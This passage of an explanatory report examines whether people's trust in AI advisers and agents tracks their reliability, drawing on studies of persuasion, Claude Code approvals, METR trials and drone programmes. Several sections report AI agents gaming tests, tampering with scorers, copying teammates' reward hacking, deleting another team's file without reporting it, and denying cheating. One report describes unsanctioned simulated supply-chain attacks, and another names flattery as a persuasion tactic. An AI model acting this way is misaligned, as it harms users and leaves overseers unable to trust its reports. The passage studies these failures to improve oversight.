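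Conversation may also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments. People answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The questions were so hard that students in an earlier test got only 47% right. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

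When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the helpful model much more often than the unhelpful one (67% of the time against 21%). Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. People could question the model for up to five minutes, but they still could not tell which kind they had. Conversations were more persuasive than a one-line hint that gave an answer, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

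People relied heavily on the model from the start and cut back only when they saw it fail. Their initial reliance was reasonable, since without the model they would have done about as well as chance. In the last conversation, the researchers sometimes made a model that had given four correct answers argue for a false one, and it persuaded people about as well as when it was right.

In one of these experiments, people also relied more on language models than on human advisers (83% against 65%), and a good record increased reliance on the models more than on the humans. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, likewise found that people rated AI advisers as more trustworthy than human ones, though also more sycophantic. But neither kind of adviser changed people's decisions about real donations, so a preference for AI advice doesn't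 always change what people do.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. Operators can check an answer by opening its citations, but if they don't, the citations may only make the answer seem more confident, much as a confident tone does.

In many jobs, operators can't quickly check whether a model's answer is correct. An operator who asks a model to write a short program can run it to see whether it works, but one who asks what an enemy commander intends may wait weeks to find out, and by then may not remember how confident the answer sounded.

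## People delegating work to AI agents over weeks and months

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. A person who gives an agent a software task may have to judge an hour's work, in which it has read dozens of files, run commands and changed code, rather than the single answer a language model gives to a question. People who use one agent every day for months learn far more about it than participants in a one-hour experiment learn about a simulated drone, so if familiarity brings trust closer to reliability, it should do so for them.

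### What reliability means for an agent

An agent can do almost every step of a long task correctly and still usually fail. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Agents do correct some of their mistakes, so the real figure may be higher. Still, an operator who watches a few good steps learns little about whether the whole task will succeed.

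*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that the average success rate isn't enough either, and adds four properties borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Property | What it means for an agent | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It gets the same result when it repeats a task | Run each task five times and compare the results |
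| Robustness | It copes with faulty tools and reworded instructions | Compare accuracy before and after rewording |
| Predictability | Its stated confidence matches its results | Compare confidence with success on each task |
| Safety | Its failures do limited harm | Count broken rules and grade their severity |

For consistency, they take the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at each task, *p*, and calculate:

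*consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²*

Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. One always succeeds at the same 80 tasks in a hundred and always fails at the other 20, so it scores 1 for consistency. The other has an 80% chance of success on every task and scores 0.36. An operator who works with the consistent agent can learn which tasks to check. Even after years with the inconsistent one, the operator would know its average success rate but not when it was about to fail. An agent that failed every time would also score 1, so the consistency score is useful only alongside the success rate.

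Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Models often failed at a task they had completed on another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Many handled faulty tools well but did worse when someone reworded the instructions.

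The agents' confidence had come to match their average success more closely, but on the general assistant tasks they had not become noticeably better at identifying which of their attempts had failed. Newer models broke fewer rules, and most violations were not severe. Rabanser and colleagues used one agent design for each set of tasks, and developers have since released stronger models, so the results may not apply to the agents people use now.

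### What experienced users approve and interrupt

When Anthropic collected its data, in late 2025 and January 2026, its programming agent Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does before returning control to the user, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

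*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* interprets the rise in automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust", but acknowledges that some users may have been adjusting the settings to suit their preferences. The rise could also mean that users had become complacent, although more frequent interruptions could mean that they had stopped checking trivial steps and learned when to step in.

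Both trends may also reflect a single change in how users oversee agents. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting the agent, but once they approve everything automatically, they have to interrupt it to stop a bad action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical than Anthropic and stresses that experienced users did not intervene much more often.

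How often users interrupt an agent can't establish whether their trust tracks its reliability. Suppose an agent makes errors in 10% of its turns, and its user interrupts 9% of all turns. If every interruption catches an error, the user catches 90% of the errors. If the user interrupts at random, they catch 9%. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know which turns contained errors.

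Experience may not have caused the changes. People who liked the agent from the start were probably more likely to stay for 750 sessions, and by then they may have been using a newer model. Following the same users over time, and comparing them before and after each new model, would help separate these explanations.

Anthropic thinks people generally give agents less freedom than they can handle, which would be undertrust. As evidence, it reports that the longest turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, rather than jumping when new models came out. It also cites an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But an agent may do five hours of human work in much less time, so 45-minute turns don't show that users were limiting it. A 50% success rate is also a good reason to check the work. Anthropic sells access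 to the agent, so it has an interest in people using it more freely.

### Clicking through permission requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence of complacency. Users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate could have reflected good judgement. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

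The testers refused the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, in which a classifier blocks risky actions without asking the user. The published totals imply these results:

| | Tester refused the command | Tester approved it |
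|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them. If they had done the same as a second check, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. A human check this weak could do harm if it led a manager to think someone was reviewing the commands carefully.

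The decline over a session may reflect boredom or habit more than growing trust. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk. In Shaw's experiment, people with more money to lose stepped in more often, so developers might check more carefully on their own projects.

Users did look closely at plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented for approval. Some of the rejected plans may have been good ones, since users may only have changed their minds about what they wanted. Still, the contrast with command approvals suggests that people supervise better when they make a few important decisions than when they make hundreds of small ones. Users could also be complacent while focusing their supervision better, because the same user could read every plan and approve every command without checking it.

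Software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests make people careless. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode protects against malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Users may not trust Claude any more than before. Researchers who want to infer trust from later usage data will have to separate people who chose the setting from those who never changed it.

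### Developers who misjudged how much AI helped

Experience with a tool doesn't guarantee that people know whether it helps them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to save them time, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

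The developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, and Dubach (2026) highlights the 39-point gap between that belief and the measured 19% slowdown. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took them about 119 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken about 80. A developer does each task only once, so nobody could see how long it would have taken the other way. The developers overtrusted the usefulness of AI, which is not the same as its reliability. A tool can give mostly correct answers and still slow people down if they have to check and adapt them.

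The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) has since published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time, so a slowdown is still possible in both groups.

METR considers the data weak and thinks AI probably helped more than the data show. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some participants ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any task had taken.

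The 18% estimate for the ten who returned is close to the 20% speedup that developers wrongly believed in a year earlier. If the estimate is right, a developer who kept believing in a 20% speedup went from badly miscalibrated to well calibrated because the tools improved. Jacovi and colleagues would not call such trust warranted, because the tools' real usefulness did not cause it.

### Learning an AI's accuracy

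Controlled studies can show more precisely how people learn from an AI's record, though over minutes rather than months. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The AI had a fixed accuracy for each kind of task. Participants estimated its accuracy and repeatedly chose whether to accept its output or act independently.

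The researchers compared these estimates with an ideal learner's. Such a learner treats a starting belief as if it came from *a* earlier successes and *b* earlier failures. After seeing *s* successes in *n* new tasks, the learner's estimate is:

*(a + s) / (a + b + n)*

Suppose someone expects 80% accuracy as firmly as if they had already seen eight successes and two failures. If the AI then succeeds at five of ten tasks, their estimate should fall to 13 out of 20, or 65%. Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, which in this example would leave the estimate at 72.5%. An operator who learns this slowly will trust a system too much after it gets worse and too little after it improves.

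People also carried beliefs from one kind of task to the next. Those whose final estimate for one task was 10 points higher started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start afresh. That seems too strict, because a model that is good at one task may well be better than average at another, just as one drone's failure can be evidence about other drones. How much to carry over should depend on how closely a system's accuracy on different tasks is related, which an operator can't know before trying the new task.

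Participants' beliefs about accuracy strongly predicted whether they delegated. Trust questionnaires have usually predicted reliance much less well, so it may be better to ask people to forecast accuracy. But if people delegate according to their beliefs, they will delegate too much or too little when those beliefs are wrong.

Experts with more time and something to win did better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. Nicknames hid which models the agents used, so players couldn't judge them by their makers' reputations. Before each game, teams picked two agents. On some questions, an agent could answer without permission unless its team had "muted" it, and a wrong answer shut out the whole team.

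Recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted an agent, and eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on. Teams gained 79% of the points they could have gained from muting with perfect foresight. By that standard, 73% of muting decisions came too late and 18% too early. The early ones were further off, by almost ten questions on average.

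However, it is unfair to judge the timing of a mute against perfect foresight. A sensible team waits for evidence before muting a teammate, which will always look late to an observer who already knows the results. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was "Christ", and its team immediately asked to mute it. A single absurd answer may be stronger evidence about an agent's reliability than an ordinary mistake, but the team could not yet know how often the agent would give such answers.

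On other questions, the players wrote down their own answer, saw suggestions from both agents and then gave a final answer. Their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the tournaments. They may have learned whom to believe, picked better agents or become better at working with one another. The agents' stated confidence was close to useless for deciding who was right when humans and AI disagreed. When an agent agreed with the players' wrong answer, the players missed a correct suggestion from the other agent 64.5% of the time.

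### Telling people about a system's limits

Operators might learn faster if someone told them in advance where a system fails. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 people in Britain, who judged an AI's assessments of 15 pictures of skin lesions. Before they started, one group saw no examples, and three others saw confident assessments, doubtful ones or both. A fifth group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same lesion could greatly change the assessment.

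Only this warning reliably affected calibration, and only when people judged individual cases. It did not reliably improve their trust in the system as a whole. Judging individual cases well may be more useful, because an operator has to decide which outputs to check.

People looking at skin lesions did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They had little chance to, since only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. Players in the trivia tournaments found out whether each answer was right, and they improved. Someone who uses an agent for months without finding out which of its results were wrong may have similarly little chance to improve.

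### Why a maker's name is a poor guide

Many operators choose an agent before they have used it, and the maker's name is an easy cue. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published tests of how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the software that scores their work. The tests cover 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeat each variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

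| Model | Maker | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

An operator who had heard good things about Gemini 4 Neon and expected the same of Gemini 3.8 Flash would have underestimated Flash's cheating rate by about 55 percentage points. The developer's name is of some use in predicting cheating, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, but rates among Google's models differed almost eightfold. Gray Swan chose scenarios in which agents could cheat, so the rates in everyday work may be quite different.

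Test scores can also give models a misleading reputation. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that a large share of 22 models' successes on a cybersecurity test involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. A buyer who looked only at the scores would have overestimated how many problems the models could solve without cheating.

### When experience goes out of date

Claude Code and similar products keep their names while the models inside them change, so an operator may feel familiar with an agent whose current version they have hardly used. Updates can make an agent worse in some respects even as it becomes more capable. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra,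 cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. These results show why one version's record may not describe the next, but they come from different tests of different behaviour, so they don't show that OpenAI fixed the problem.

Even a long record without failures rules out only fairly high failure rates, and an update makes that record weaker evidence, though not necessarily worthless. Suppose that, based on past updates, an operator thinks there is an 80% chance that a new version fails 1% of the time and a 20% chance that it fails 10% of the time. After 17 tasks in a row without a failure, the probability of the 10% failure rate drops below 5%. The operator could check all of the first 17 tasks after an update and, if none fails, return to checking selectively, provided that the later tasks are similar.

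Experience with one agent may also fail to predict how it behaves in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An operator who sees one agent cheat therefore has good reason to check the others, even if each had an excellent record working alone.

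### An agent's own account of its work

At the end of a long task, an operator may read only the agent's summary. Honest summaries would make checking much easier, but agents sometimes leave out what the operator needs to know. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

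An agent's reports can be truthful most of the time, yet one that mentions no cheating may still be weak evidence that the agent didn't cheat. Suppose an agent cheats on 10% of tasks, discloses the cheating in 30% of those cases and never reports cheating that didn't happen. An admission then makes it certain that the agent cheated, but a report that mentions no cheating lowers the chance only from 10% to 7.2%.

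Operators can get better evidence from sources the agent can't alter, such as a separate log of its actions or tests it hasn't seen. Tests it can see are less useful. When Vaid's agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Operators can also thoroughly check a few finished tasks chosen at random. Over months, these checks would produce a record of errors, which reading summaries does not provide.

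### Drone wingmen and the US Air Force

The US Air Force plans to fly uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, alongside piloted fighters. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, expects simulations and exercises to be key to building operators' trust in these aircraft, according to Defense News. Simulators can show a pilot failures that might not occur in years of real flying. But an aircraft's record in a simulator is informative only to the extent that the simulator matches real conditions, and it applies only to the software version the pilot used.

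Companies that work with the military also want to build trust. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a panel at an Air Force conference that September, where Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, argued that operators with only seconds to stop a drone attack must trust their weapons enough to "push that button". He wants people to approve AI's decisions at first, and eventually just to start the process and stay out of it.

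Hiatt called the technology "physics fact", which may fairly describe a weapon's ability to disable a drone. But that ability doesn't guarantee that the software will pick out the right drone, and Patriot crews learned in 2003 how different the two abilities can be.

The Air Force could also use its exercises to compare pilots' forecasts with an aircraft's results after each software update. If an update made the aircraft perform worse and the forecasts stayed the same, pilots would be basing their trust on how it performed before the update.
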